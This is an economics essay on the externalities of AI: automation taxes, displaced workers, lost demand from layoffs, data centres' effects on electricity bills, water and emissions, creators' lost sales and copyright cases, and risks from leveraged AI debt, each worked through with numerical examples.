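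Other evidence suggests that rents may matter less. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) studies US workers who lost their jobs in the Great Recession and finds that the extra pay offered by particular employers explained only a small part of their lost earnings. However, this result comes from a recession, and workers can also earn rents that come with an industry or an occupation.

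The best remedy depends on why the wage is high. If a licensing rule keeps the wage high, the government could relax the rule without restricting the technology. The clerk would still lose the rent, but the firm would have no reason to buy the $25 machine.

### Taxes on workers and machines

Taxes can have a similar effect. Suppose the firm still pays $27 an hour for the clerk, but $7 of that is tax. The clerk takes home $20 and values an hour of free time at the same amount. An untaxed machine that costs $25 an hour saves the firm $2. The clerk stops working and is no worse off, but the treasury loses $7, so the net loss is again $5. If the clerk soon found another job at the same pay, the treasury would lose almost nothing, so the harm depends on displacement reducing how much people work or earn.

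Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The effective rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. They calculated that the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. The rate on labour should be lower because other problems in the labour market already reduce employment. Changing to these rates would raise employment by 4%, reduce the range of automated tasks by about 4% and increase welfare by only 0.38% of consumption.

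If taxes were at the right level, there would be no other reason to discourage automation unless rents differed between jobs. If the government cannot change the existing taxes, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend an additional automation tax of about 10%, so that firms replace workers only where a machine cuts costs by more than that. This would raise employment by 1.14%. Firms that decided not to automate because of the tax would lose little, because automating would have saved them less than 10%.

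The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, objects in *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* that this account leaves out the productive work cashiers can do once self-checkout machines replace them. But workers in the model can move to other tasks, so the disagreement is about how much they produce there, and therefore how much automation adds to output.

US tax law has again become more favourable to machines since those estimates were made. A 2025 act restored the right to deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* notes that this lowers the cost of capital.

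*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* counts displacement among the externalities of AI and discusses taxes aimed at its effect on payroll tax revenue. But not all lost revenue is a loss to society. If wages fall and profits rise by the same amount, the government collects less because it taxes profits more lightly, but the owners keep the difference. Society loses when displaced people work less, or when the government makes up the shortfall with taxes that discourage other useful activity.

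### What displaced workers lose, and what others lose

Workers who lose their jobs often earn less for years. Lachowska and colleagues found that this was mainly because workers' hourly pay fell at once and recovered slowly, if at all. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills listed in online job advertisements to measure how fast each occupation was changing. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a worker's old occupation require skills the worker lacks, so the worker moves to a lower-paying occupation that uses the old skills.

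A Goldman Sachs study compared workers displaced by technology with people in steadier occupations, using four decades of records on more than 20,000 Americans. The CHRO Association reports in *When tech replaces jobs the fallout can lasts years* that the displaced workers took longer to find a job and suffered a pay cut more than 3% larger. Their earnings also grew more slowly over the next decade than those of workers who had never lost a job.

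Statistics for a whole occupation can hide such losses. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) compared the text of patents with descriptions of jobs to distinguish technologies that replace labour from those that make it more productive. Technologies that made labour more productive raised employment and total pay in the occupations they affected, but older and highly paid workers already in those occupations tended to earn less.

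The table sorts the losses by who bears them and whether anyone gains the same amount (own analysis).

| Loss | Who bears it | Does anyone gain the same amount? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower pay for the same work | The worker | Yes, the employer or its customers |
| Work not done during unemployment or retraining | Mostly the worker | No |
| Damage to health | The worker, family and whoever pays for treatment | No |
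| Unemployment benefits | Taxpayers or employers | Yes, the worker |
| Tax on work that nobody now does | The public | No |
| Lower wages in occupations that displaced workers join | Workers already there | Yes, their employers or customers |

Job loss can harm workers without being an externality. Workers who expect a long job search or damage to their health have a reason to accept lower pay to stay, so an employer that can negotiate with them has a reason to take those harms into account. It has no such reason to consider the cost to taxpayers or to whoever pays for medical treatment. Freelance translators usually have no contract with the company whose software replaces them, but they can cut their prices to compete with it. Many cannot do so for long without savings or credit.

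Governments can already charge employers for part of the public cost. Beraja and Zorzi point out that US firms that have laid off more workers pay higher payroll tax rates, and that some states require severance pay after certain mass layoffs. Both policies make a firm bear some of the cost of its layoffs, whether or not AI is the reason for them. Displaced workers also spend less, which may reduce other firms' sales.

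### How much displacement AI has caused

The studies that Lichtenberg summarised in May 2026 mostly found that AI had little effect on employment. A working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research found no meaningful change in total employment from AI adoption. In a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. The US Census Bureau found modest changes, with nearly as many increases as decreases, and the Budget Lab at Yale University described the labour market as largely stable.

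The main exception was a study by Stanford researchers, which found a 16% relative decline in employment since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. George replied that the same researchers had found growth in entry-level jobs where AI assists workers instead of replacing them.

These figures cover only the period up to early 2026, and total employment can stay stable while many people move to worse-paid work. If the losses fall mainly on the young, limited borrowing may matter more than the high pay of the affected professions suggests, because people in their early twenties have had little time to save. But they also have fewer specialised skills to lose.

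Some economists expect much greater disruption. Anton Korinek told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Displaced workers would then lose far more, but Beraja and Zorzi's argument for a temporary tax would no longer apply. Without better-paid jobs to move to, workers would have no higher future income to borrow against, so slowing automation would not help them through a transition. The main reason to support them would be fairness.

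## Job loss: whether automation destroys demand for other firms

Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend, so businesses that didn't lay them off may lose sales. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue that competing firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group, and that only a tax on automation fully solves the problem. Their case depends on whether the lost spending leaves useful goods unmade or only makes the same goods cheaper.

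### What one layoff costs other firms

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, N identical firms sell to the same customers, who include their own workers. A task costs w in wages if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost pay, through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the industry by

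ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Suppose the wage is $50,000 a year, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3 and AI costs 30% as much as a worker. Automating a task saves the firm $35,000. The displaced worker recovers $15,000 of the lost pay, so their income falls by $35,000 and they spend $17,500 less on the industry's products. If ten firms share sales equally, the firm that automated loses $1,750 in revenue and its nine rivals lose $15,750 in total.

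Firms also have to pay to fit AI into their work, and they start with the easiest tasks. This integration cost rises steadily from zero for the first task to k for the last. If a task costs $25,000 to integrate, the firm gains $35,000 − $25,000 − $1,750 = $8,250 by automating it, but all ten firms together lose $7,500.

Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms could agree to maximise their total profit, they would automate only (s − ℓ)/k. The difference is

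excess automation = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

The table shows the result if k is $50,000 (own calculation).

| | Each firm decides alone | All ten decide together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost sales they take into account, per task | $1,750 | $17,500 |
| Share of tasks automated | 66.5% | 35% |
| Extra profit compared with no automation, averaged over all tasks | $582 | $3,063 |

A firm can foresee all this and still have no reason to automate less, because its rivals' layoffs will reduce its sales by the same amount whatever it does. Competition makes the problem worse, because a monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales its layoffs cause, while one of a hundred firms would bear 1% of it. The joint optimum in the table counts only profits, and a government that also cared about workers' incomes would want even less automation.

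Automation can leave every firm worse off than if none had automated. Suppose integration is free and AI costs $40,000 a task, saving only $10,000. Each firm automates everything because its own lost sales are only $1,750 a task, but once all ten have done so, each is $7,500 a task poorer. With these values of λ and η and free integration, this can happen only if AI costs more than 65% of the wage (own calculation). If AI instead costs $15,000, with integration still free, automating everything is also best for the firms as a group.

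Falk and Tsoukalas's solution is a Pigouvian tax equal to the loss that falls on rivals:

tax per automated task = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In this example, the tax is $15,750. It reduces the saving from automation to $19,250, and each firm then chooses to automate 35% of its tasks. The size of the tax depends heavily on η, which measures how much income displaced workers recover. If η were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the tax would be $4,500.

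### Why they reject other remedies

A universal basic income goes equally to people with and without jobs, so it adds the same amount to spending no matter how much firms automate. Firms earn more, but automating another task still saves $35,000 and costs the firm $1,750 in sales. The extra spending may even attract more firms into the industry, so each would bear less of the loss its automation causes.

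A tax on profits doesn't help either, because taking, say, 20% of whatever a firm earns doesn't change which choice earns it the most.

Giving workers a share of profits returns some money to the firms' customers. But even if workers received all the profits, firms would automate 28.6 percentage points too much, compared with 31.5 points without profit sharing (own calculation from Falk and Tsoukalas's formula).

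Bargaining between a firm and its workers can raise severance pay, but most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, which take no part in the talks. Firms could bargain with one another instead. If five of the ten agreed to act together, they would still automate 52.5% of their tasks, and the other five would benefit from their restraint without limiting their own automation. Members would also be tempted to cheat, because rivals can't easily observe how much a firm has automated.

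Retraining and wage insurance work better in the model because they raise η and so reduce the lost spending. They remove the problem only if displaced workers recover all their lost income.

If AI becomes so cheap that automating every task maximises the firms' joint profit, there is no longer any excess automation for a tax to correct. In that case, Falk and Tsoukalas favour a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

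Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, replied in the newsletter *Forward Future* that the payment fails only because Falk and Tsoukalas define it as a constant. He argues that a guaranteed income would let people retrain, hold out for a better job or start a business, which might raise η. Falk and Tsoukalas had cautioned that their result did not cover every kind of basic income, and they describe basic income as a complement to the tax.

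Santens cites a study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who found that Alaska's annual payment to residents had no effect on overall employment. This is some evidence against the fear that people would stop working, but it doesn't show that displaced workers would recover more of their pay. People who hold out for a better job also earn less while they wait.

### Who gains when prices fall (own analysis)

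In the basic model, AI produces the same amount in each task as a person did. The industry's output is therefore fixed, so when customers spend less, firms sell the same quantity at a lower price.

Suppose the ten firms make a million units a year and customers spend $60 million on them, or $60 a unit. One layoff reduces spending by $17,500, so the price falls by just under two cents. All million units still sell, because other customers buy the ones the displaced worker no longer buys.

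| Effect of automating one task | |
| --- | --- |
| Firm's saving | +$35,000 |
| Revenue lost by all ten firms | −$17,500 |
| Customers' gain from lower prices | +$17,500 |
| Displaced worker's loss | −$35,000 |
| Total before integration costs | $0 |

When prices fall, customers gain as much as firms lose in revenue, so this part of the loss is a pecuniary externality. Falk and Tsoukalas's measure of welfare includes profits and workers' income but not the customers' gain.

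The total is zero because the worker's new income happens to equal the cost of AI. If that income comes from new work, and the worker places no value on extra free time, the automation only replaces $15,000 of labour with $15,000 of AI. Society then loses because the firm also pays to integrate the AI.

But the cause is a rent, not lost demand. The firm was paying $50,000 for time worth only $15,000 elsewhere, the kind of rent Acemoglu and Restrepo studied. The rent might justify an even larger tax than $15,750, but its size doesn't depend on how many competitors the firm has.

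The firms' owners now have money that workers used to spend. If the owners buy other things with it, other industries gain sales. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich owners buy few additional mass-market goods, and that the firms making those goods can't quickly switch to luxuries. This explains why mass-market firms lose, but the firms that sell to the owners still gain.

If the owners save the money, interest rates normally fall until someone else borrows and spends it. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the externality is then pecuniary and that standard theory gives no reason for a corrective tax. They say the externality is not merely pecuniary when interest rates can't fall far enough or displaced workers can't borrow. But their model covers a single period and has no interest rate, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the loss in either case. Limited borrowing can make automation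 inefficient, but Beraja and Zorzi's argument for this is about when workers receive their income, not what rival firms sell.

Falk and Tsoukalas also changed several assumptions to see whether the excess automation would disappear. If wages fall as firms automate, the saving from automation and the lost spending both shrink, but firms still automate too much unless wages fall all the way to the cost of AI. Falk and Tsoukalas call that solution "Pyrrhic" because workers would be so badly paid. But employers or their customers would gain from the lower pay.

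If AI produces more per task than a person, excess automation grows, because each firm also automates to take sales from its rivals. In the model, total spending doesn't depend on output, so a 20% increase in output only lowers prices and adds nothing to measured welfare. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this understates the real gain to consumption. In this version, the corrective tax rises with AI's productivity, so it would be highest where buyers have the most to gain.

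If owners spend part of their profits in the same industry, there is less excess automation. With the numbers above, owners who spent half of their $35,000 saving there would replace the whole $17,500. The model would still have some excess automation, but only because the money firms spend on integrating AI never returns to the industry.

Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, for example in customer support, though they say displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for a clear test. Falling profits wouldn't be conclusive, because competition can also reduce them by forcing firms to pass savings on to customers. Unsold goods and idle equipment would be better evidence of lost demand.

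### What happens when firms can expand

Lower prices usually lead people to buy more. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht uses this point to argue that prices act as a brake in a similar scenario, described as having "no natural brake", in which layoffs reduce spending and lead to yet more automation.

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people and customers buy more when prices fall. Unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points when AI cost as much as a human worker, but by only 4.1 points when it cost 70% as much. Cheaper AI displaced fewer people because it led firms to expand. Firms in Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model can't expand because their output is fixed. The simulation is not evidence about any actual economy, and the number of workers AI displaced in it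 depended on how strongly customers responded to prices.

Lost demand can do more damage to businesses that need a minimum number of customers. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, study local services such as law offices and design studios. Their analysis allows wages to fall. They note that "no income disappears from the economy", but income leaves the local market because distant AI suppliers and owners spend it elsewhere.

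In their model, a firm with a full team earns more from each customer but has a larger payroll. Suppose automation would save a firm $500,000 in wages, while keeping the team earns it an extra 20 cents for every dollar spent in the local market. If the market is worth $3 million, the team brings in an extra $600,000, so the firm keeps the team. If other firms' layoffs shrink the market to $2 million, the team brings in only $400,000 extra, and this firm automates too. Lower wages make the team cheaper to keep, but they also reduce what local workers spend.

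The same town could therefore settle into a stable state with either many workers and customers or few of both. Banerjee and Wang recommend a charge on automation, plus temporary support until enough firms have rebuilt their teams. They find that the town is better off with more workers, but their comparison covers only the local economy. A national government would also have to count the gains in places where the money goes.

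### How lost spending can cause a slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, describe an economy in which lost spending does reduce output. Workers spend everything they earn, while capital owners, the richest 10%, save part of their income. In their numerical example, automation raises the owners' share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's productive capacity by 10%. Wages adjust slowly, and the central bank at first leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged.

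Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners. Workers buy $60 of the goods, and owners buy the other $40 for consumption or investment. Automation then raises owners' share of income to 43% and the output possible at full employment to $110. If the interest rate doesn't change, owners' purchases match their income only when that income is $40. Output therefore falls to about $93, where owners' 43% share equals $40. Workers' income falls to about $53, and unemployment rises.

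If automation reduces demand for other firms, that is an aggregate demand externality. Each firm automates to cut its costs and increase its sales, but when many do so, even the firms that automated may sell less. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity".

If the central bank instead keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom. Workers' income falls at first, because their share drops before firms make the investments that raise output. Their income eventually reaches about $63, or 57% of $110 (own calculation).

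Keeping everyone employed may temporarily raise inflation. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall. Wages in dollars are slow to fall, so prices must rise instead. If the central bank prevents this inflation, employment drops for a while.

Once the investment boom ends, full employment may require an interest rate below zero, because workers receive a smaller share of income and consumer spending is therefore weaker. If the central bank can't cut rates that far, the slump returns.

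Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes. With a 10% subsidy, a worker who earns $30 an hour costs the employer $27. This holds down prices and supports workers' spending. In the model, the government pays for the subsidy with a lump-sum tax on capital owners. When the economy is already at full employment, the subsidy reduces investment, because the central bank has to raise interest rates to offset the extra spending.

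The size of any slump is uncertain. Fornaro and Wolf call their choice of numbers "highly speculative" and do not predict that AI will cause a slump.

### Taxing automation or restoring spending

Falk and Tsoukalas, like Fornaro and Wolf, argue that firms ignore the sales their automation costs other firms. The two pairs recommend different policies because their models allow different things to change. Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model has fixed output and no interest rate, so the main way to raise joint profits is to change how much firms automate. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation lets the economy produce more, and the government can restore the lost spending without giving up that gain.

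On Fornaro and Wolf's numbers, blocking the new automation would keep output at $100, while accepting it and restoring full employment would eventually raise output to $110 (own analysis). The case for an automation tax is stronger if interest rates can't fall any further and the government can't or won't support spending in other ways. Even then, ℓ(1 − 1/N) would probably be the wrong rate. It counts the full price of each lost sale, but society loses only Farhi and Werning's "wedge" between the price and the cost of production. However, people who lose income from a lost sale may cut their own spending, which adds to the damage.

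A subsidy for workers and a tax on machines both make people cheaper relative to machines. Fornaro and Wolf assume their subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. The subsidy's benefits come from cheaper hiring and higher spending, so the government does not have to decide which uses of AI count as automation.

### If AI raises the demand for workers

A tax designed for an economy in which AI replaces workers can do harm if AI makes workers more valuable instead. Falk and Tsoukalas allow for this by letting η exceed 1, which means displaced workers move to better-paid jobs. If η is 1.2 in the example with ten firms, each automated task adds $5,000 to spending on the industry. Firms automate 71% of tasks, although 80% would be best for them jointly, so the right policy is a subsidy of $4,500 a task. If the government had fixed the tax at $15,750, firms would automate only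 39.5% (own calculation).

*AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by extending a standard macroeconomic model of automation. A fixed tax that suits an economy where AI mostly replaces labour causes large welfare losses where AI mostly complements it. A fixed subsidy has the opposite problem. Choi and Connell propose a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise. Of the policies they compared, only this rule increased welfare in both cases.

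To put the rule into practice, Choi and Connell would first equalise taxes on labour and capital. They would then introduce a national sales tax on AI use, with a rate that could go below zero. An independent body would adjust the rate based on changes in real wages or on the unemployment that AI causes.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a related surcharge on large firms' income from AI, with the revenue going to households that spend most of any extra income. The surcharge would begin or increase when signs such as rapid AI investment and a falling labour share suggested that too little of the gain was reaching those households. The paper's baseline indicator for 2026 is close to zero.

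Both proposals require separating AI's effects on the economy from those of other causes. For example, real wages also fall when energy prices jump, and taxing AI would not help with that. A fall in real wages can also be a poor guide to how automation will eventually affect workers (own analysis). In Fornaro and Wolf's boom, workers lose at first and gain later. Choi and Connell's rule would tax automation in the early years, when the economy needs investment to produce those gains. That would delay the boom, although it could still help displaced workers who cannot borrow while they wait.

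## Electricity bills, creators' sales and AI debt: harms that mix both kinds

Displaced workers lose mainly through one price, the wage. A household near a new data centre, whose computers may train or run AI, can lose in several ways at once. The market price of electricity may rise, the utility may charge all its customers for new power lines, and the power plants that supply the data centre may emit more carbon dioxide. A remedy for one of these may do nothing about the others. AI's effects on writers' sales and on financial markets are also mixed.

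### The market price of power

In competitive electricity markets, the grid operator runs the cheapest power plants first and pays all of them the price of the most expensive one it needs. Suppose a region uses 1,000 megawatt-hours in an hour at $40 each. A data centre adds 100 more, and the price rises steadily to $44 as more expensive plants start up. Existing customers pay $4,000 more for the same power, and all of that goes to the plants that were already running, so the customers' loss is a transfer to generators. The data centre pays $4,400 for its own power, which covers the roughly $4,200 it costs to produce.

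In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled which power plants across the United States would have run in each hour with and without data centres, to separate costs from transfers. They found that data centres added $34.4 billion to wholesale payments between 2021 and September 2025. Of this, $21.8 billion covered the cost of producing more power, and $12.6 billion was a transfer to generators. But $7.0 billion of the transfer was in regions where regulators base prices on utilities' costs, so Kay and colleagues expect customers there to get it back eventually. Data centres are customers too, so they paid some of the $12.6 billion themselves (own analysis).

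Data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% on average, but by more than 10% in the region that includes northern Virginia. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centres, they added less than $1 a megawatt-hour, probably because the state has built so much new supply.

PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states, holds auctions in which it pays plants to be available in a future year. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, and would have gone higher without a cap. A high price normally encourages investors to build plants, which then brings the price down, but investors have held back because they don't know how many data centres will open or how PJM will change its rules.

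Customers are also paying for data centres that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reports that PJM's market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of one auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, including $6.2 billion for those not yet built. This is mostly a transfer if the money goes to existing power plants, but it is a waste if investors build plants for data centres that never open. Some customers don't pay the auction price because they have long-term contracts or their own supply (PJM, 2026).

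A shortage of power plants also creates a technological externality, because each new data centre then makes a blackout more likely for everyone on the grid (own analysis). PJM has proposed that, from June 2027, it would cut power first to large users that have not arranged their own capacity. It would also stop buying capacity for them at auction (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). Data centres would then bear more of the risk they create, and other customers would not have to pay for reserves to protect them. In November, the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

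### Power lines and the Ohio tariff

New data centres may need power lines and substations as well as power. A utility usually recovers the cost of this equipment by asking a state regulator to let it raise rates across its whole territory (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). If a data centre pays less than the cost of connecting it, other customers subsidise it. This loss also comes through a price, but there is a clear friction because the regulator has set the price of a service below its cost.

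Suppose site A is worth $50 million more to a company than site B, but site A needs a $100 million power line and site B needs none. If the company has to pay only $40 million towards the line, it chooses site A and is $10 million better off. Other customers pay the remaining $60 million, so the choice causes a net loss of $50 million. If the company had to pay for the whole line, it would choose site B.

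The effect of new electricity demand on the grid can vary greatly by location. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated adding 5 gigawatts of demand at different places in Texas without building anything new. From May to October, the grid failed to deliver 34.5 gigawatt-hours with the demand in Houston and 18,700 gigawatt-hours with it in Childress.

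Utilities also risk building for demand that never arrives. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to create a special tariff for data centres. Large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). AEP Ohio's *Data center tariff* allows up to four years to build up demand, followed by eight more years. The law firm Vorys notes that the minimum used to be 65%, and that companies with weak credit must now provide more collateral.

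Suppose a data centre contracts for 100 megawatts but uses only 40 once the build-up period is over. At an illustrative charge of $10 a month per kilowatt, it would owe $400,000 a month for its actual use. The old minimum would have raised that to $650,000, and the new one raises it to $850,000. The minimum charge gives companies a reason not to reserve capacity they may not need, which a tax on electricity use would not do.

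Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement behind the tariff. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households, says the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs onto residential bills. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association also objected, and complains in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that nobody produced an analysis showing that costs would otherwise shift to other customers. Its expert testified that the tariff could add several billion dollars to customers' costs, and the association points out that AEP credited the minimum charges with raising its revenue. Whether that revenue helps other customers depends on whether the regulator uses it to lower their rates.

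Wisconsin's regulator has gone further and ordered data centres to pay the full cost of the power infrastructure they need, according to TechRadar's *The storm is here*. But state rules may not apply to the cost of regional transmission lines. In July 2026, consumer advocates from five states complained that a federal order on PJM had left open who should pay for network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

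### How much bills have risen

Data centres can also lower other people's bills. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre adds $10 million to the annual cost and uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours, the grid cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.8 cents.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, concluded that this effect had prevailed, estimating that data centres lowered the average household's rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. A simple comparison between states could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used differences in data centre growth that they could link to a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, which they assumed had no other effect on power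 prices. Two of the three work for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities, but they warn that a shortage of supply could reverse the effect.

Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Who Pays for Growth?*. In their study of individual utilities from 2010 to 2024, the arrival of data centres raised residential rates by 2.1%, and average rates at investor-owned utilities by 5.6%. Rates rose less where the grid became better used, which fits the mechanism Watten and colleagues describe. The two studies compare different things, and both end in 2024, before PJM's high auction prices took effect, so neither settles what is happening now.

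Zhou and colleagues estimated how 371 announced data centres, which would need 38.9 gigawatts, would affect Texas in 2030. In their main case, household power costs rise by 1.64 cents a kilowatt-hour in summer, or $16.40 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for $11.24 of this and transmission charges for $5.20, so making data centres pay for every new power line would remove less than a third of the increase. Letting companies build gas plants beside the data centres would reduce the increase to $9.20.

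### Are the higher bills an externality?

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen treat rising electricity bills as strong evidence of an externality. They define an externality as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect and that those who cause it do not fully bear. Their list of AI externalities also includes worker displacement, environmental damage, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk. They accept that replacing workers is not an externality in itself, but argue that its wider effects may be.

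They give several reasons for including bills. Utilities set prices to suit the public, so prices don't reflect the full cost of serving data centres. Residents pay for grid upgrades and for capacity that utilities build when they overestimate demand. The costs also fall on particular places, often rural and poor ones, while the people who use AI live all over the world.

The points about upgrades and overestimated demand describe a mispriced service, and the Ohio tariff addresses both directly. The uneven burden is a reason to help poorer households, but it doesn't turn a transfer into an externality. A higher wholesale price hurts customers through the price itself, and generators receive what customers lose, so it isn't a cost that the market has failed to reflect. On the test used here, rising bills are therefore a sign that something may be wrong, but a regulator has to find out which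 part of the bill has risen (own analysis).

Water is a stronger case. Faivre and Cen note that data centres often cool their computers with drinking water, and that utilities charge for the cost of delivering water, not for its scarcity. If a data centre lowers the pressure in its neighbours' taps or depletes the aquifer under their wells, it harms them directly. A charge that rises with local scarcity, or a limit on withdrawals, would address this harm. A charge on drinking water would also encourage companies to use recycled water.

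Carbon emissions are a technological externality too. Kay and colleagues estimated that by 2025 data centres were adding 5 to 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a month. At $51 of damage per ton, that is $3 billion to $9.7 billion a year. The usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax on emissions from every source. A tax on data centres' electricity would be cruder, because it would charge the same for wind power as for coal. Where a carbon tax already exists, it could also charge twice for the same damage. Faivre and Cen say governments should avoid this double charge.

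### What creators lose

AI can cost writers and artists money by competing with them, by using their work without payment, and by making new work less worthwhile.

If a company uses AI to make a $5 picture instead of paying an illustrator $200, the illustrator's loss is pecuniary, like the translators'. This would be true even if nobody had trained the AI on the illustrator's work.

Training on a book doesn't use it up, so a fee for training on existing books would transfer money from AI companies, or their customers, to authors. Faivre and Cen nevertheless count unpaid use as an externality, even where it is lawful, because creators bear costs that AI companies do not. Authors also create an externality in the other direction (own analysis), because they benefit AI companies that don't pay them, much as Pigou's forest benefits nearby farms. People tend to produce too little of a benefit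 they can't charge for.

Suppose writing a gardening guide takes $20,000 worth of an author's time. The guide is worth $50,000 to the public, including people who get its advice from a chatbot. Before AI, the author would have earned $25,000 from sales, but now expects $15,000.

| | If the guide already exists | If the author has yet to write it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens | The author earns $10,000 less | The author doesn't write it |
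| Effect on others | Readers save what the author loses | The public loses $50,000 of benefit |
| Net loss to society | None | $30,000 |

A licence fee of just over $5,000 from AI companies would make the guide worth writing again. But the harm isn't always this large. A bestselling author may earn so much more than it takes to keep them writing that lower sales only reduce their economic rent. AI can also make books cheaper to write, and some of its output may be as useful as what it replaces. Charging for training also discourages uses that would take nothing away from anyone else.

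### Market dilution and US copyright law

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for copying their books to train its Llama models. Meta relied on fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In deciding whether a use is fair, a court must consider, among other things, how the copying affects the market for the original work. Courts normally worry that people will use the copy instead of buying the original.

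Judge Vince Chhabria described a different harm, market dilution, in his June 2025 decision. A model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of new ones, which together can take sales from the originals even if none copies a sentence from them. Chhabria thought this would do little harm to famous authors but could stop new ones from selling enough to keep writing. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors suing it had offered almost no evidence of dilution. He also rejected their claim for lost licence fees as circular, since they would be owed fees only if the law already gave them the right to charge for training.

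That same week, Judge William Alsup found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use. He rejected the dilution argument, comparing it to complaining that schools produce competing authors by teaching children to write. Alsup saw only competition, while Chhabria was also concerned about the incentive to create. Lost sales alone don't show that Chhabria's concern is justified, because competition causes them too. A fall in the number of worthwhile new books would be better evidence (own analysis).

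By late 2026, US courts had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is lawful. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (*The Rio Times*, November 2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of legal cases to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books, but a settlement doesn't decide whether training is lawful.

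If the problem is a weaker incentive to create, the remedy is a right to charge for training, or another payment that rewards new work. Bargaining with each author would be expensive, so an organisation could sell licences on behalf of many authors. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing AI companies and exempting those that pay creators. They warn that an exemption based on the total amount paid would encourage a few large deals, while one based on the number of creators paid would encourage many small ones. A tax on profits could support creators who have lost income, but it would give companies little reason to change how they use creative work.

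### When falling AI prices force people to sell

AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). These companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank says this borrowing may be raising interest rates around the world. Higher rates make loans more expensive for governments and households but also increase what savers earn, so on their own they are another transfer.

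When AI shares or bonds fall in price, their owners lose and the next buyers pay less. The fall may reflect a real loss, for example if a data centre turns out to be useless. But if investors paid for the data centre with their own money, they bear that loss themselves, so it is not an externality.

Borrowing changes this. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of AI bonds, bought with $80 million of borrowed money and $20 million of its own. Its lenders require its own money to be at least 20% of its holdings. If the bonds fall by 5%, they are worth $95 million, and the fund has only $15 million of its own left. That supports only $75 million of holdings, so the fund must sell $20 million of bonds. If many funds do this at once, prices fall again and force more sales. Sound businesses with similar assets may then have to cancel useful investments, through the collateral externality that Dávila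 and Korinek describe.

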